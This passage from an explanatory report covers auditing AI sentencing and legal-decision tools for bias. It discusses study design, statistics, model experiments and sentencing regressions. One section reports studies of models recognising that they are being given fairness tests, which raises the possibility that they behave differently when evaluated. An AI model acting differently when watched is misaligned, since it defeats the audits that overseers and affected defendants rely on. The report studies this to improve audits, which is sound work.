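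When the tool outputs a number, the auditor subtracts one version's result from the other's. If the tool writes summaries, reviewers can check which facts from a fixed list appear in each summary, without knowing which version it came from.

Yes-or-no answers need more care, because some will change even when the file doesn't. Young and Matthews cite a test in which a clinical AI agent chose a different action in 8.7% of pairs of identical runs. The auditor should therefore run unchanged files twice to measure this inconsistency. If 9% of decisions change between identical runs and 10% change with a new name, the name may have had very little effect. But the direction of the changes also matters, because if 8% change from approval to refusal and 2% change the other way, the name has reduced approvals by 6 percentage points.

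### How many files and how many runs

Running each version several times and averaging the results reduces this noise. A sample of 100 judges can show how judges in general decide, because judges differ in their training and opinions. But 100 runs of one model only show more precisely how that model handles that file.

*From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) warns that treating runs as independent participants inflates the sample size and makes confidence intervals too narrow. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Messing's finding that standard errors in typical evaluations of language models are 40% to 60% too small. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) recommends planning around the number of independent units rather than the number of runs. In an audit of one tool, these units are mainly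 the case files.

Suppose an auditor has K files and runs each version of every file m times. Let s be the standard deviation of the tool's recommendations across repeated runs of the same version. The true effect may also vary between files, because a change of name might add three months to the sentence in one file and nothing in another. Let t be the standard deviation of that effect across files.

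The average of m runs has a variance of s²/m, where variance is the square of the standard deviation. The difference between the averages for the two versions therefore has a variance of 2s²/m. Variation in the true effect adds t², and averaging over K files divides the total by K:

standard error of the mean paired difference = √[(t² + 2s²/m) / K]

This assumes that the files are independent and that both versions have the same run-to-run spread. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives more general formulas for paired and clustered data. The table shows the result when t is 2 months and s is 3 months.

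| Files (K) | Runs per version (m) | Total runs | Standard error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 200 | 10 | 4,000 | 0.17 months |
| 200 | 100 | 40,000 | 0.14 months |
| 800 | 10 | 16,000 | 0.09 months |
| 2,000 | 1 | 4,000 | 0.10 months |

Making ten times as many runs on the same 200 files barely lowers the standard error, because the extra runs reduce only the 2s²/m term. Even with infinitely many runs, the standard error would be 0.14 months. Using four times as many files halves the standard error. An auditor who made 40,000 runs but ignored t would report a standard error of 0.03 months, about a fifth of the correct figure.

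Someone has to redact and check every file, so running each version a few times is a reasonable compromise. If preparing files took no work, the best plan would be to use as many as possible and run each version once, except that the auditor would still need to run at least one version of some files more than once to separate s from t.

Names raise a similar problem. If every file uses the same two names, adding files measures the effect of those two names more precisely but reveals little about the groups they stand for. Facchini's study used only six names for each ethnic group. One model's preference for founders with French names disappeared within a year. This change was highly significant when Facchini treated every reply as independent, but not after grouping replies by name and correcting for the number of tests. Drawing a new pair of names at random from a long list for each file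 largely avoids the problem, because differences between names then become part of t.

### Familiar cases and obvious tests

A language model's training text may include published judgments and well-known experiments. For example, the war crimes appeal that Spamann and Klöhn gave to judges came from a real case with a known outcome. A model that has memorized the outcome may repeat it whoever the defendant is, which would hide an effect that an unfamiliar case would reveal.

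To avoid this, Young and Matthews used six unpublished cases alongside 50 published ones. They acknowledge that the unpublished cases describe textbook conditions, so only the exact wording was new to the models. An auditor can use cases that courts decided after the model's training cutoff, or confidential files if the law and the tool's security allow it.

Models can also recognize a test. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, sent 40,726 requests to five models, most of them about hiring, lending and medical triage. Some requests showed four applications that were identical except for names suggesting different races, and the models always ranked these equally. When the researchers asked what such a request was for, the models described it as a fairness or bias test 89% of the time.

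The models also gave equal ranks when the four applications differed only in a hobby or neighbourhood, and were just as likely to call that request a fairness test. The ties may therefore have been the right answer for otherwise identical applications. They don't show that the models were hiding a preference, or how the models would treat the same people in ordinary use.

Showing a model one version at a time makes a test much less obvious. When the models described the purpose of single applications in their own words, they never called it a fairness test. How often models appear to recognize a test also depends on how researchers ask. When the models had to choose the purpose from a list that included a fairness test, they chose that option for 74% of a set of disguised requests that contained no demographic comparison.

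### Wording, order and version changes

If a tool compares several people at once, their order can affect the result. In Vohra and Ravikiran's rankings, being listed first gave an advantage of 0.094 standard deviations, while the largest demographic effect was 0.049. The difference could be due to chance, but an auditor should still put each version in each position equally often.

The wording of the instructions can matter too, though Gaebler and colleagues found only modest variation when they rephrased theirs. In Vohra and Ravikiran's study, a large apparent effect of rewording disappeared once they compared the same applications. Rewording had seemed to turn a small advantage for Black applicants into a disadvantage, but the Black names in this part of the study were on weaker applications, which averaged 2.96 out of 5 under the original wording, compared with 3.39 for those with White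 names. A paired test avoids this mistake by giving both names to every file. If officials write their own instructions to a chatbot, the auditor should also test a range of the instructions they use.

Even a well-designed audit can go out of date. Facchini tested the same dated version of GPT-4.1 with identical prompts in September 2025 and September 2026. The preference for founders from elite universities fell from 0.47 to 0.37 standard deviations, and a joint test of nine effects showed that the overall pattern had changed. Facchini repeated the test five weeks later and detected no further change. It is unclear whether the provider altered the model or only the way it ran. Facchini could not repeat the audit in the same way for the three other models from 2025, because providers had retired two and the hosting service no longer offered the third through the type of access the audit used.

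The auditor should record the model version that the provider reports with each reply, which Facchini did not do in 2025. Rerunning a fixed set of files at regular intervals would help catch changes the provider does not announce.

### Choosing the test in advance

An auditor who can easily run thousands of tests can keep going until one gives the desired result. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) demonstrates this with anchoring, the effect by which a roll of the dice influenced judges' sentences. Vaccaro tried 2,430 versions of one test, covering every combination of nine models, three background instructions, three distances between the anchor and a typical answer, three ways of presenting the anchor, five questions and two rules for outliers.

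Vaccaro measured each result on an index where 0 means the anchor had no effect and 1 means estimates moved as far as the anchor did. People typically score between 0.3 and 0.6. The AI results ranged from below 0, where estimates moved away from the anchor, to above 1. A researcher could have picked versions that showed human-like anchoring, no anchoring or reverse anchoring.

Some of this variation is probably real, since models may differ in how strongly they anchor. An audit of a deployed tool also involves fewer choices, because the court or agency has already picked the model and its instructions. Fixing those two would reduce Vaccaro's 2,430 versions to 90, which is still enough for an auditor to choose a convenient result.

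Vaccaro's remedy is preregistration: before collecting data, the auditor publishes the exact model version, prompts, main outcome, statistical test and rules for unusable replies, and discloses any pilot tests. If several wordings or settings are reasonable, the auditor can list them all in the plan and commit to reporting every result.

Horton and colleagues, whom Vaccaro quotes, doubt that preregistration is useful when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. Vaccaro replies that the low cost makes it more necessary, because researchers can try many more versions of an experiment without anyone noticing. The expense of recruiting people used to limit this, but tests on software have no similar limit. A dishonest auditor could still run the tests first and register the plan afterwards, so a vendor's preregistered audit of its own product is less convincing than one by an outsider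 with access to the logs.

Running many tests at once can produce false positives even when the tests are preregistered. Young and Matthews made 1,386 comparisons in their larger study. At the usual 5% threshold, about 69 would look significant by chance even if the models treated every group identically. The simplest correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, so an auditor making 36 comparisons would use about 0.14% instead of 5%. Young and Matthews used a less strict correction, and none of their comparisons passed it. None of Vohra and Ravikiran's 36 planned comparisons did either.

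### What a null result can show

A null result is useful only if the audit could have detected an effect large enough to matter. Suppose the audit with 200 files and ten runs per version finds an average difference of 0.1 months, with a 95% confidence interval from about −0.2 to 0.4 months. The result is reassuring if the auditor decided beforehand that half a month was the smallest average difference that mattered, but inconclusive if the limit was a quarter of a month. The auditor can't derive this limit from statistics, because it depends on how much unequal punishment is legally acceptable.

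A study can be conclusive about one outcome but not another. Young and Matthews could rule out average differences of more than one point on a ten-point scale of pain severity. But their smaller study could not rule out gaps of about 20 percentage points in decisions to give opioids, so they describe those results as "no detected difference, not proof of none".

An auditor can check a test's sensitivity by adding a known disparity to the data and seeing whether the analysis finds it. Vohra and Ravikiran added a disparity of 0.50 to their triage rankings and estimated it at 0.48. They could not reliably distinguish added disparities of 0.10 or less from zero, so they could have missed a real bias of that size.

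An average effect of zero can also hide large effects on individual files. In the sentencing example, suppose the name has no effect on average but t is still 2 months. If the effects are normally distributed, the name changes the recommended sentence by more than two months in nearly a third of files, raising it as often as lowering it. The auditor can detect this from the spread of the differences between versions. With ten runs per version, those differences would have a standard deviation of 1.3 months from noise alone, and 2.4 months if t is 2 months.

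Some of that extra spread may come from the particular names rather than from race. To check, the auditor can swap two names from the same racial group and measure the spread again. If the spread is just as large, the tool is sensitive to names in general, which is still a form of inconsistency.

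## What experiments on AI models have found

In two legal disputes that researchers had already tested on US federal judges, the leading AI models followed the law more closely than the judges did and mostly ignored details meant to arouse sympathy. In other experiments, models' answers changed with a defendant's race or wealth, or with a dice roll. A model that resists one extralegal factor may be sensitive to another, and the influence of such factors depends largely on how fully the law settles the answer.

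### Sympathy and precedent

In the first version of *Judge AI*, released in January 2025, Posner and Saran gave OpenAI's GPT-4o the war crimes appeal in which federal judges had been much harsher on an unrepentant defendant than on a remorseful one. GPT-4o decided the appeal 25 times for each of the four combinations of defendant and precedent. It upheld the conviction in 49 of 50 runs when the precedent favoured upholding it, and in about 38 of 50 when the precedent favoured reversal. It upheld the conviction about 6 percentage points more often for the remorseful defendant, a difference that chance could explain.

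Precedent therefore influenced GPT-4o's decisions but did not determine them. Posner and Saran suggest that the model may lean towards upholding convictions because most real appeals fail. The precedent was also only persuasive, so a judge could lawfully decline to follow it. GPT-4o differed most from the judges when the defendant was remorseful and the precedent favoured upholding his conviction. It upheld the conviction every time, but only 40% of the judges did.

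When the researchers repeated the experiment with the same seed numbers, which should make a model's output repeatable, the overall pattern held but 24 of the 100 individual decisions changed. A court using such a tool could therefore have given identical appeals different outcomes.

The researchers also tried to make GPT-4o's decisions more like the judges'. When they told it to consider sympathy, it mentioned the remorseful defendant's reconciliation work but dismissed it as no excuse for his crimes. Sympathy affected its decisions only when they asked it to assess the conviction as a legal scholar. They describe this as a step closer to the judges, but they also report that GPT-4o agreed more often with the sympathetic defendant's conviction, the opposite of what the judges did.

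Later models gave more varied results. GPT-4o could not take in the whole trial judgment, which averaged 164,000 words, so it worked from summaries of the judgment and the precedent. Posner and Saran ran eight further tests on models that could read the complete documents. Four showed a sympathy effect, one in the reverse direction. None of the tests that used summaries showed one. Posner and Saran think the summaries probably removed the subtle cues about the defendant. But GPT-4o received the agreed facts and the lawyers' briefs word for word, and these contained the cues. Its remarks about reconciliation show that it had them. The difference may come from the models or from the amount of text they read.

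A war crimes appeal is far from a judge's normal work. In the follow-up, *Silicon Formalism*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-5 the car accident case that Klerman and Spamann had tested on 61 federal judges. A passenger has suffered $750,000 worth of pain, disfigurement and similar harm. The judge must decide whether to apply Kansas law, which in the case materials caps such damages at $250,000, or Nebraska law, which has no cap.

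Which state's law applies depends on where the court sits. A Wyoming court follows a rule and applies the law of the place where the accident happened. A South Dakota court follows a looser standard and applies the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case, which the experiment treated as the state where both people lived at the time of the accident. The eight versions varied the court, the location and which party was more sympathetic. For instance, one party was a paramedic in some versions and a drug dealer in others.

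GPT-5 chose the expected law in all 200 runs, 25 for each version. The judges chose it in 32 of 61 cases, or 52%. They chose it more often under the rule (10 of 13) than under the standard (22 of 48), although this difference could be due to chance. Neither GPT-5 nor the judges showed a significant sympathy effect.

Posner and Saran checked whether GPT-5 had recognized the experiment. When they asked it to name the study the materials came from, it could not, and several times it wrongly credited the law professor Cass Sunstein. Telling the model that it was in an experiment did not change its results. Still, all 200 runs concerned one dispute, so GPT-5 could make mistakes in other disputes over which state's law applies.

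Seven other models decided the same case, and none showed a significant sympathy effect.

| Model | Decisions that followed the expected law |
| --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 100% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92% |
| GPT-4o | 90% |
| o4-mini | 79% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 75% |
| Federal judges | 52% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 50% |
| GPT-4.1 | 50% |

GPT-4.1 scored 50% because it was right every time under South Dakota's standard and wrong every time under Wyoming's rule. It apparently always applied the law of the state where both people had lived. An auditor who saw only the overall score could mistake this consistent legal error for random guessing.

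### Race, wealth and other personal details

Mock-jury cases leave more room for judgement because the decision-maker has to weigh testimony. Sun and colleagues gave the 24 versions of Fraser and colleagues' sexual assault trial to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-preview, an early reasoning model that works through intermediate steps before answering. They ran each version 32 times on each model, for a total of 2,304 responses.

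The models convicted 21% of the time, compared with 49% for the human participants, even though the models rated the defendant's probability of guilt slightly higher (about 64 out of 100, compared with 59). The models' threshold for convicting seems to have been higher. Most of their convictions must have come from the two OpenAI models, because Claude's odds of convicting were around 2% of o1-preview's in two of the regressions.

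Like the human participants, the models were harsher on the White defendant, whose odds of conviction were 1.58 times those of the Black defendant. They were also harsher on the dentist, whose odds were 1.25 times those of the landscaper, whereas occupation had no robust effect on the human participants. The number of accusers, which can be legitimate evidence, had a much larger effect than race or occupation. Having five accusers instead of one multiplied the odds of conviction by about 18.

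Before giving a verdict, the models answered nine questions, such as how typical a sex offender the defendant seemed and how worried they were about appearing racist. These questions could have revealed the purpose of the test, but they did not create the pattern, because GPT-4o and Claude had also been harsher on the White defendant in a pilot study without them. The models rated White defendants as less credible and as more typical sex offenders, and these ratings statistically accounted for part of the race effect. That doesn't prove that a stereotype caused the verdicts, because the same underlying tendency could have produced both.

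Sun and colleagues also showed the models pairs of transcripts, side by side, that differed in only one detail. In this format, o1-preview judged the landscaper more likely to be guilty than the dentist, the opposite of the pattern in single transcripts. GPT-4o was evenly split, and Claude mostly refused to choose. If a tool reads one file at a time, an audit that relied on side-by-side comparisons could therefore report a bias in the wrong direction.

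Hu, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on Trial*, tested a much wider range of details. They started with 1,100 Chinese criminal judgments and replaced the text stating a particular fact with an alternative. The facts included the defendant's sex and wealth, the judge's age, and whether the court broadcast the trial online. Using 65 kinds of detail and 161 possible values, they produced a dataset of 177,100 altered case descriptions, called JudiFair. They excluded cases in which a detail could matter legally, such as bribery cases when they varied the defendant's occupation. They then had 16 models sentence the defendants and calculated three measures of fairness.

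They measured inconsistency as the share of cases in which the sentence changed when a detail changed. This share averaged roughly 15% to 18% across the 15 models they ran at the least random setting. It doesn't separate the effect of the detail from ordinary variation between runs, which can occur even at that setting.

Their measure of bias detects changes in a consistent direction. For each detail, they used a regression to compare the sentences a model gave to different versions of the same case. With 96 comparisons per model, about five would look significant at the 5% level by chance. Fourteen of the 15 models had significantly more than that. The calculation treats the comparisons as independent, although they reuse the same judgments, so it may overstate the certainty. It also counts how many details mattered rather than how many months they added to the sentences.

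The biases tended to match those that researchers have found in real courts. When a defendant's sex affected a model's sentences, women generally received shorter ones, and when household registration mattered, people registered in rural areas usually received longer ones. The defendant's wealth had a significant effect in 10 of 13 models, and the victim's age in only one. The level of the court was among the details that most often produced bias, even though the facts of the crime stayed the same. Models may have learned to associate higher courts with longer sentences because those courts generally hear more serious cases.

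The remaining measure is unequal error, which means that a model's sentences were further from the real ones for some groups than for others. To show how this differs from bias, Hu and colleagues give the example of a model that gives men 100 months and women 200 when the real sentence for both is 150. The model is biased against women, but its error is 50 months for each group. Fourteen of the 15 models had significantly unequal errors.

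The models also missed the real sentence by about 65 months on average, which would make them unsuitable for recommending sentences even if they treated every group alike. Real sentences are a questionable benchmark for fairness, because a model that perfectly copied a biased court would have no error. This may help explain why the more accurate models in the study tended to be more biased.

Making the models' output more random reduced the number of statistically significant biases. Random variation makes a bias of any given size harder to detect, so this reduction does not mean the models became fairer.

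### Random numbers and reworded problems

A model can treat demographic groups almost equally and still respond to information irrelevant to the case. In *Are AI Decision Models Biased?*, Imperatrice, Kameneva and colleagues (2026) tested Jev, a TypeSafe model that returns choices, scores and probabilities for other software to use and doesn't write text. They collected 41,500 responses between 30 September and 5 October 2026.

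One test adapted the experiment in which legal professionals threw dice before sentencing. Jev received a shoplifting case and the sum of two dice, then rated the appropriate sentence on a scale from 3 to 9 months. The researchers collected 500 responses for each possible sum.

| Dice total | Legal professionals | Jev |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 5.28 months | 6.25 months |
| 9 | 7.81 months | 6.55 months |
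| Difference | 2.53 months | 0.30 months |

Jev's shift was about an eighth of the human one, but the dice still made a difference of nine days in jail. The comparison is only approximate. Jev gave a probability for each point on the scale, and the researchers calculated the sentences by averaging the points, weighted by those probabilities. TypeSafe warns in its documentation against reading such scores as exact values. The scale also allowed only sentences between three and nine months, and Jev's average confidence was at most 17.6% for any dice total.

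Race and gender had very little effect in a separate test, in which Jev recommended an opening price for a car buyer. The researchers used 125 names, with and without a statement of the buyer's ethnicity and gender. The only statistically clear racial gap was $12.30, on prices of around $29,500, and it favoured Black buyers.

Jev's results on a famous probability problem show the risk of testing a model only on well-known material. The problem is to decide whether a person is more likely to have a certain job, or to have that job and also belong to an activist group. The combination can never be more probable than the job alone, though people often choose it. Jev answered the original version correctly in all 500 responses, but it answered an adapted version wrongly in all 500, with an average confidence of about 95%. The researchers then wrote 30 more problems of the same kind, and Jev was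 wrong in 54% of 15,000 responses.

Jev may have memorized the original problem, although the experiment does not prove this. The mistake would matter in court, because a claim that depends on several facts can't be more probable than any one of them. The dice experiment is famous too, and Imperatrice and colleagues tested only one version of it, so Jev might respond to irrelevant numbers more strongly in an unfamiliar case.

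The order of the options also affected Jev's answers. In one task, it had to choose between eliminating a small risk and reducing overall harm more. It chose the greater reduction 99.6% of the time when that option came second and 65.6% of the time when it came first. A legal tool that chooses from a list of possible rulings could have the same weakness.

### Models that play biased jurors

Some experiments give a model a personality and ask how such a person would decide. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran asked GPT-4o to predict how 25 federal judges would vote on the war crimes appeal. It predicted 17 or 18 votes to uphold the conviction in every version, so it missed the large effect that the defendant's character had on real judges. The model simulated the judges poorly, but that is little evidence of how it would decide the appeal itself.

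*When Does Defendant Statement Matter?* (Wu, 2026) simulated jurors on a much larger scale. GPT-5.4 wrote 500 disputed US criminal cases for a benchmark called JuryBench, and a practising lawyer reviewed them. Each case had two alternative defendants, one who fitted a common stereotype and one who defied it. Twenty models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, each played 12 jurors whose politics ranged from strongly conservative to strongly liberal. They decided each case with and without an emotional statement from the defendant. Wu reports 432,000 decisions, although 20 models deciding every version would have made 480,000.

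Simulated jurors assigned conservative politics chose more serious verdicts than neutral ones, and those assigned liberal politics were the most lenient. In most models, a defendant's statement worked better when the defendant's background suited the juror's politics. On average, though, the statements made verdicts harsher in 15 of the 20 models, and some jurors treated remorse as an admission of guilt. Between 68% and 86% of verdicts stayed the same, depending on the model.

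These results don't show that a court tool built on the same models would favour conservatives or liberals. A model that becomes harsher when told to play a conservative juror may be simulating that juror well. Wu intends the benchmark for lawyers who rehearse a trial before a simulated jury. They need the simulation to reproduce real jurors' biases, but a tool that advises a judge should not have those biases.

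A simulator should therefore be tested on whether its decisions match those of real people with the same backgrounds, and a decision tool on whether its recommendations stay the same when only an extralegal detail changes. Wu's experiment could still matter to an auditor if a tool's instructions describe the official who will use it, because that description might change the tool's advice.

### Why the results differ

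The legal questions in these experiments left the models very different amounts of freedom.

| Study and models | Question | Freedom the law left | Extralegal effect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Posner and Saran, GPT-5 | Which state's law applies | Little under the rule, more under the standard | None from sympathy |
| Posner and Saran, GPT-4o | Whether to uphold a conviction | Some, because the precedent was not binding | None detected from sympathy |
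| Sun and colleagues, three models | Whether the defendant is guilty | A lot, because the evidence was disputed | Harsher on White and high-status defendants |
| Hu and colleagues, 15 models | How long a prison term should be | A lot, within sentencing law | Significant bias in 14 models |
| Imperatrice and colleagues, Jev | How long a prison term should be | A lot, between 3 and 9 months | 0.3 months from a dice roll |

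The models responded more to extralegal details where the law left the answer open. In the war crimes appeal, for example, the newer models that showed a sympathy effect did so mostly when the precedent favoured reversal. They almost always upheld the conviction when the precedent favoured upholding it. GPT-5 gave the same answer all 25 times in every version of the accident case, so its perfect score doesn't show how sympathy would affect its answers in a close case.

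A bias can shift a sentence in months by a few days, but it shows up in a choice between two options only if it changes the decision. In one test, Jev rejected a bad investment in all 2,000 responses, so its choices showed no sign of the human tendency to keep spending on a failing project. But the probability it gave to investing rose from 1% to about 6% or 7% when the original version of the problem mentioned money already spent. If a court's software sent a case to a judge whenever a probability crossed a threshold, a shift like this could change what happened to someone even though Jev's preferred answer stayed the same. An auditor should therefore record any probabilities a tool produces as well as its final choice.

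Hu and colleagues found that demographic details produced bias more often than non-demographic ones. But Jev barely responded to a buyer's race, and the mock-jury models were harsher on White defendants. An audit that covers only race and sex could miss the effects of wealth or of an irrelevant number.

The experiments also differ in size. With 50 runs for each defendant, the GPT-4o study had only about a one-in-three chance of detecting a true sympathy effect of 10 percentage points. JudiFair has around 1,100 cases for each kind of detail, so it can detect much smaller effects. One study can therefore find "no effect" and another "significant bias" even if the models behave similarly.

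It is less clear whether newer and larger models are fairer. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro did best in the accident case, but GPT-4o did much better than GPT-4.1 and o4-mini, which OpenAI released later. Hu and colleagues found that neither a model's size nor its release date was significantly related to its bias. They tested mostly small and medium-sized models without reasoning, and the one reasoning model they mention, from DeepSeek, did not have notably fewer problems. The two studies also measured different things, and a model can get better at finding the correct rule without becoming less sensitive to a defendant's wealth when it chooses a sentence.

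Many of these models are now several generations old. Auditors can use the results to decide what to test in a current tool, but not as a substitute for testing it.

### Whether ignoring sympathy makes a better judge

Formalism is the strict application of legal rules. Its supporters value predictable decisions and worry that judges who look beyond the rules are making law instead of applying it. Posner and Saran give the example of bail in New York. State law required judges to consider only the risk that a defendant would not return to court, but many also considered the seriousness of the crime. A formalist would see a tool that ignored seriousness as an improvement.

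This view treats law as something like a game with fixed rules, so a model that applies the rules more reliably is a better judge. In the insurance case *Snell v. United Specialty Insurance Co.*, a federal appeals judge consulted an AI model about whether installing a trampoline counted as "landscaping". Kieffaber (2025) compares the judge's 2024 opinion to the chess champion Garry Kasparov's defeat by the computer Deep Blue, which made people wonder whether everything else was "just chess" as well.

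Legal realists hold that judges respond to more than formal rules, and many think judges sometimes should. On this view, a judge who departs from a rule can prevent an absurd or unjust result and help keep the public's trust. Posner and Saran lean this way. Their main argument, which also underlies Posner's question about law students, is that if GPT-4o was a better judge than the professionals, then so were the students, who decided the war crimes appeal in much the same way.

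The argument is weaker than it looks because the experiment tested only a timed exercise in applying an unfamiliar precedent. Students might be better than judges at that exercise but worse at running a trial or recognizing when a rule has an exception. Similarly, GPT-4o could have outperformed the judges on the exercise without being a better judge overall.

The accident case gives the realists some support. South Dakota's standard lists several connections that a court may consider, so Posner and Saran doubt that every judge who departed from the expected answer was wrong. One judge chose Kansas because the accident, the car rental and the medical treatment all happened there. The judges may also have thought the damages cap unjust. They chose Nebraska, which had no cap, in 69% of cases, although it was the expected answer in only 54%. There were too few judges to confirm this explanation,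 and it doesn't explain why nine judges chose Kansas, which had the cap, under the South Dakota standard when the expected answer was Nebraska.

Many of the departures were mistakes rather than wise uses of discretion. Under the South Dakota standard, 26 judges gave an unexpected answer, and 14 of them wrote that the driver and passenger lived in different states. The driver had moved only after the accident, and the legal test depends on where people lived when it happened. GPT-4o made the same mistake in 12 of its 21 wrong decisions, while GPT-5 got the answer right every time.

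It also helps to separate sympathy for a person from concern about a just result. A judge who dislikes the damages cap may want full compensation for every badly injured passenger, likeable or not. A judge who acts on sympathy would award more to the paramedic than to the drug dealer for the same injuries. The law may allow the first judge's concern, particularly under a flexible standard, but the second judge treats like cases differently.

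GPT-5 showed no sign of either tendency. In the Wyoming versions where the accident happened in Kansas, two of the five judges avoided the cap by citing a public policy exception, while GPT-5 applied Kansas law in all 50 runs. The experiment cannot show whether GPT-5 was accurate or rigid, because that depends on the legal question of whether the exception applied.

Training a model to decide more like a judge would create a different problem. Models learn from published opinions, which can leave out what influenced the decision. In the April 2026 lecture, according to the University of Chicago Law School, Posner called the gap between judges' stated and actual reasons the "paradox of the official story". A model that fully imitated the judges in the war crimes experiment would be harsher on the unrepentant defendant and write an opinion that cited only the law. Posner and Saran doubt that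 a democracy would accept such a judge.

They suggest a narrower role for AI in low-stakes disputes, where it could apply rules mechanically if the public broadly agreed that it should, and human judges could review the results. Posner told the lecture audience that in close cases he wanted a human to "flip the coin so we can argue about it".

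## Using sentencing-disparity regressions on case records and tool logs

In a vignette experiment or a paired test, the researcher decides what goes into each file. Real defendants differ in their offences, criminal histories and lawyers, and nobody assigns these at random. In a records study, researchers therefore use regression to compare defendants who are alike in the features that the authorities recorded. The decisions are real, but the comparison can be wrong if the records are incomplete or inaccurate.

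### The standard sentencing regression

A typical study of US federal sentences fits an equation like this one:

ln(S) = a + b·G + c₁·(offence) + c₂·(criminal history) + c₃·(guideline range) + error

S is the sentence in months, and G is 1 for Black defendants and 0 for White defendants. The guideline range is the range of prison terms that the federal sentencing guidelines recommend. Judges had to follow it until 2005 and still have to consult it. The most important coefficient, b, measures the gap that remains between Black and White defendants who match on everything else in the equation. Because the equation uses the logarithm of the sentence, Black defendants' sentences are exp(b) times as long as those of matching White defendants, so a b of 0.126 means they are 13.4% longer. A similar regression works for yes-or-no outcomes, as in the Baldus study of death sentences in Georgia.

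The U.S. Sentencing Commission (2023), the agency responsible for the sentencing guidelines, found a 13.4% sentencing gap between Black and White men in its latest demographic analysis. It studied more than 300,000 people sentenced in fiscal years 2017 to 2021 and controlled for the personal and offence characteristics it had data on.

| Comparison | All sentences | Chance of probation | Prison terms only |
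| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Black men, compared with White men | 13.4% longer | 23.4% lower | 4.7% longer |
| Hispanic men, compared with White men | 11.2% longer | 26.6% lower | 1.9% longer |
| Hispanic women, compared with White women | 27.8% longer | 29.7% lower | 5.9% shorter |
| Women, compared with men | 29.2% shorter | 39.6% higher | 11.3% shorter |

Most of the racial gap came from the decision whether to imprison someone, even though 94% of the people in the study went to prison. Among those who did, the gap was largest for terms of 18 months or less, where Black men's sentences were 6.8% longer than White men's. For terms over five years, Black men's sentences were about 1% shorter.

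Comparing only prison terms can be misleading. If judges imprison Hispanic women for offences that would get White women probation, more of the Hispanic women in prison will be there for minor offences, and their average term will be shorter. This may be why their prison terms were shorter while their sentences overall were longer. An auditor of a sentencing tool should therefore test whether it recommends prison or probation separately from the length it recommends.

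According to Gilna's *U.S. Sentencing Commission Report*, the Commission's previous report put the gap between Black and White men at 19.1% for fiscal years 2012 to 2016. The Commission then changed its methods, so the lower figure in its later report doesn't show that the gap narrowed. The Commission's chair, Judge Carlton Reeves, also warned that it had no data on decisions by police and prosecutors.

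### Following cases from arrest

Those missing decisions can account for much of the gap. In *Racial Disparity in Federal Criminal Sentences*, Rehavi and Starr (2014) linked records from four federal agencies and followed 36,659 men from arrest to sentence. The men entered the system between 2006 and 2008, and the main analysis excluded drug cases. Black men received an average of 65 months in prison and White men 38, counting sentences without prison as zero.

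Rehavi and Starr then added controls one group at a time. They used quantile regression, which estimates gaps at chosen points in the range of sentences, such as the median, instead of at the average. Because zero has no logarithm, researchers must choose how to count people who received no prison time, and quantile regression is less sensitive to that choice.

| What the regression held constant | b at the median | Black men's sentences |
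| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 0.721 | 106% longer |
| Arrest offence and whether the case had several suspects | 0.340 | 40% longer |
| The same, plus criminal history | 0.131 | 14% longer |
| The same, plus age, education and court district | 0.087 | 9% longer |
| The same, plus whether prosecutors first filed a charge with a mandatory minimum | 0.043 | 4% longer |

Compared with White men who had similar arrests and backgrounds, Black men had 1.75 times the odds of facing a charge that carried a mandatory minimum, a prison term that the judge cannot go below. For an average defendant, that meant a probability of 12.4% instead of 7.5%. Prosecutors have a lot of freedom in deciding whether to bring these charges. If police find a gun in the car that took a burglar to the scene, the prosecutor can allege that the burglar carried it during a violent crime, which adds a mandatory five years.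 The prosecutor can also "swallow the gun" and charge only the burglary.

Black men's offences could have been more serious in ways the arrest codes missed, so the 9% gap does not prove discrimination. Rehavi and Starr checked this for the cases where they had the arresting officers' notes. The gap barely changed when they controlled for details such as guns and child victims, or for whether the defendant had a publicly funded lawyer, a sign of poverty. The arrest offence is still an imperfect measure of what someone did, and police may not treat everyone alike when they make arrests.

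### Two opposite errors

In a hypothetical court, the same judge sentences 100 burglars from Group A and 100 from Group B. Some had a gun, which is a legitimate reason for a longer sentence. Prosecutors can choose whether to file a separate gun charge.

| | Group A | Group B | Sentence for each |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No gun | 80 | 60 | 20 months |
| Gun, but no gun charge | 15 | 20 | 40 months |
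| Gun and gun charge | 5 | 20 | 80 months |
| Average sentence | 26 months | 36 months | |

The average sentence is 10 months longer in Group B, which also had twice as many guns. A researcher who does not know who had guns might attribute all 10 months to unequal treatment. This error is omitted-variable bias, which occurs when an analysis leaves out a relevant factor that differs between the groups.

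A second researcher controls for both the gun and the gun charge. Within each row of the table, the two groups receive identical sentences, so this researcher finds no gap. But prosecutors filed the gun charge in half of Group B's gun cases and only a quarter of Group A's. The charge is a tainted control, meaning a control that itself results from unequal treatment, so holding it constant hides that treatment.

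The correct calculation holds the gun constant but not the charge. Burglars with guns received 50 months on average in Group A and 60 in Group B. If prosecutors had charged Group B's gun cases at Group A's rate, Group B's average would have been 32 months. Unequal charging therefore accounts for 4 of the 10 months, and the difference in guns for the other 6. (A standard regression that controlled only for the gun would report 2.8 months, because it weights the two kinds of case differently.)

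Guideline ranges cause the same problem because they depend on the crime of conviction and on facts that the two sides often negotiate in a plea deal. Starr and Rehavi (2013), in *Mandatory Sentencing and Racial Disparity*, note that a study that controls for the recommended sentence leaves out any disparity from charging, plea bargaining or fact-finding. Starr (2012), in *Estimating Gender Disparities in Federal Criminal Cases*, measured the gender gap from arrest instead and found that it averaged over 60% in women's favour, much more than most earlier studies had reported.

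Arrest counts can also be tainted. If police patrol one neighbourhood more heavily, its residents will be arrested more often for the same behaviour. An analyst who controls for prior arrests will then treat the effect of the patrols as a difference in criminality.

Whether a control is tainted depends on the question. In the invented court, holding the charge constant correctly shows that the judge treats people with the same facts and charges alike. It gives the wrong answer only if the question is whether the justice system punishes the same conduct equally. A sentencing tool that copied this judge would pass a test that holds the charge constant, but it would still carry the prosecutors' disparity into its recommendations.

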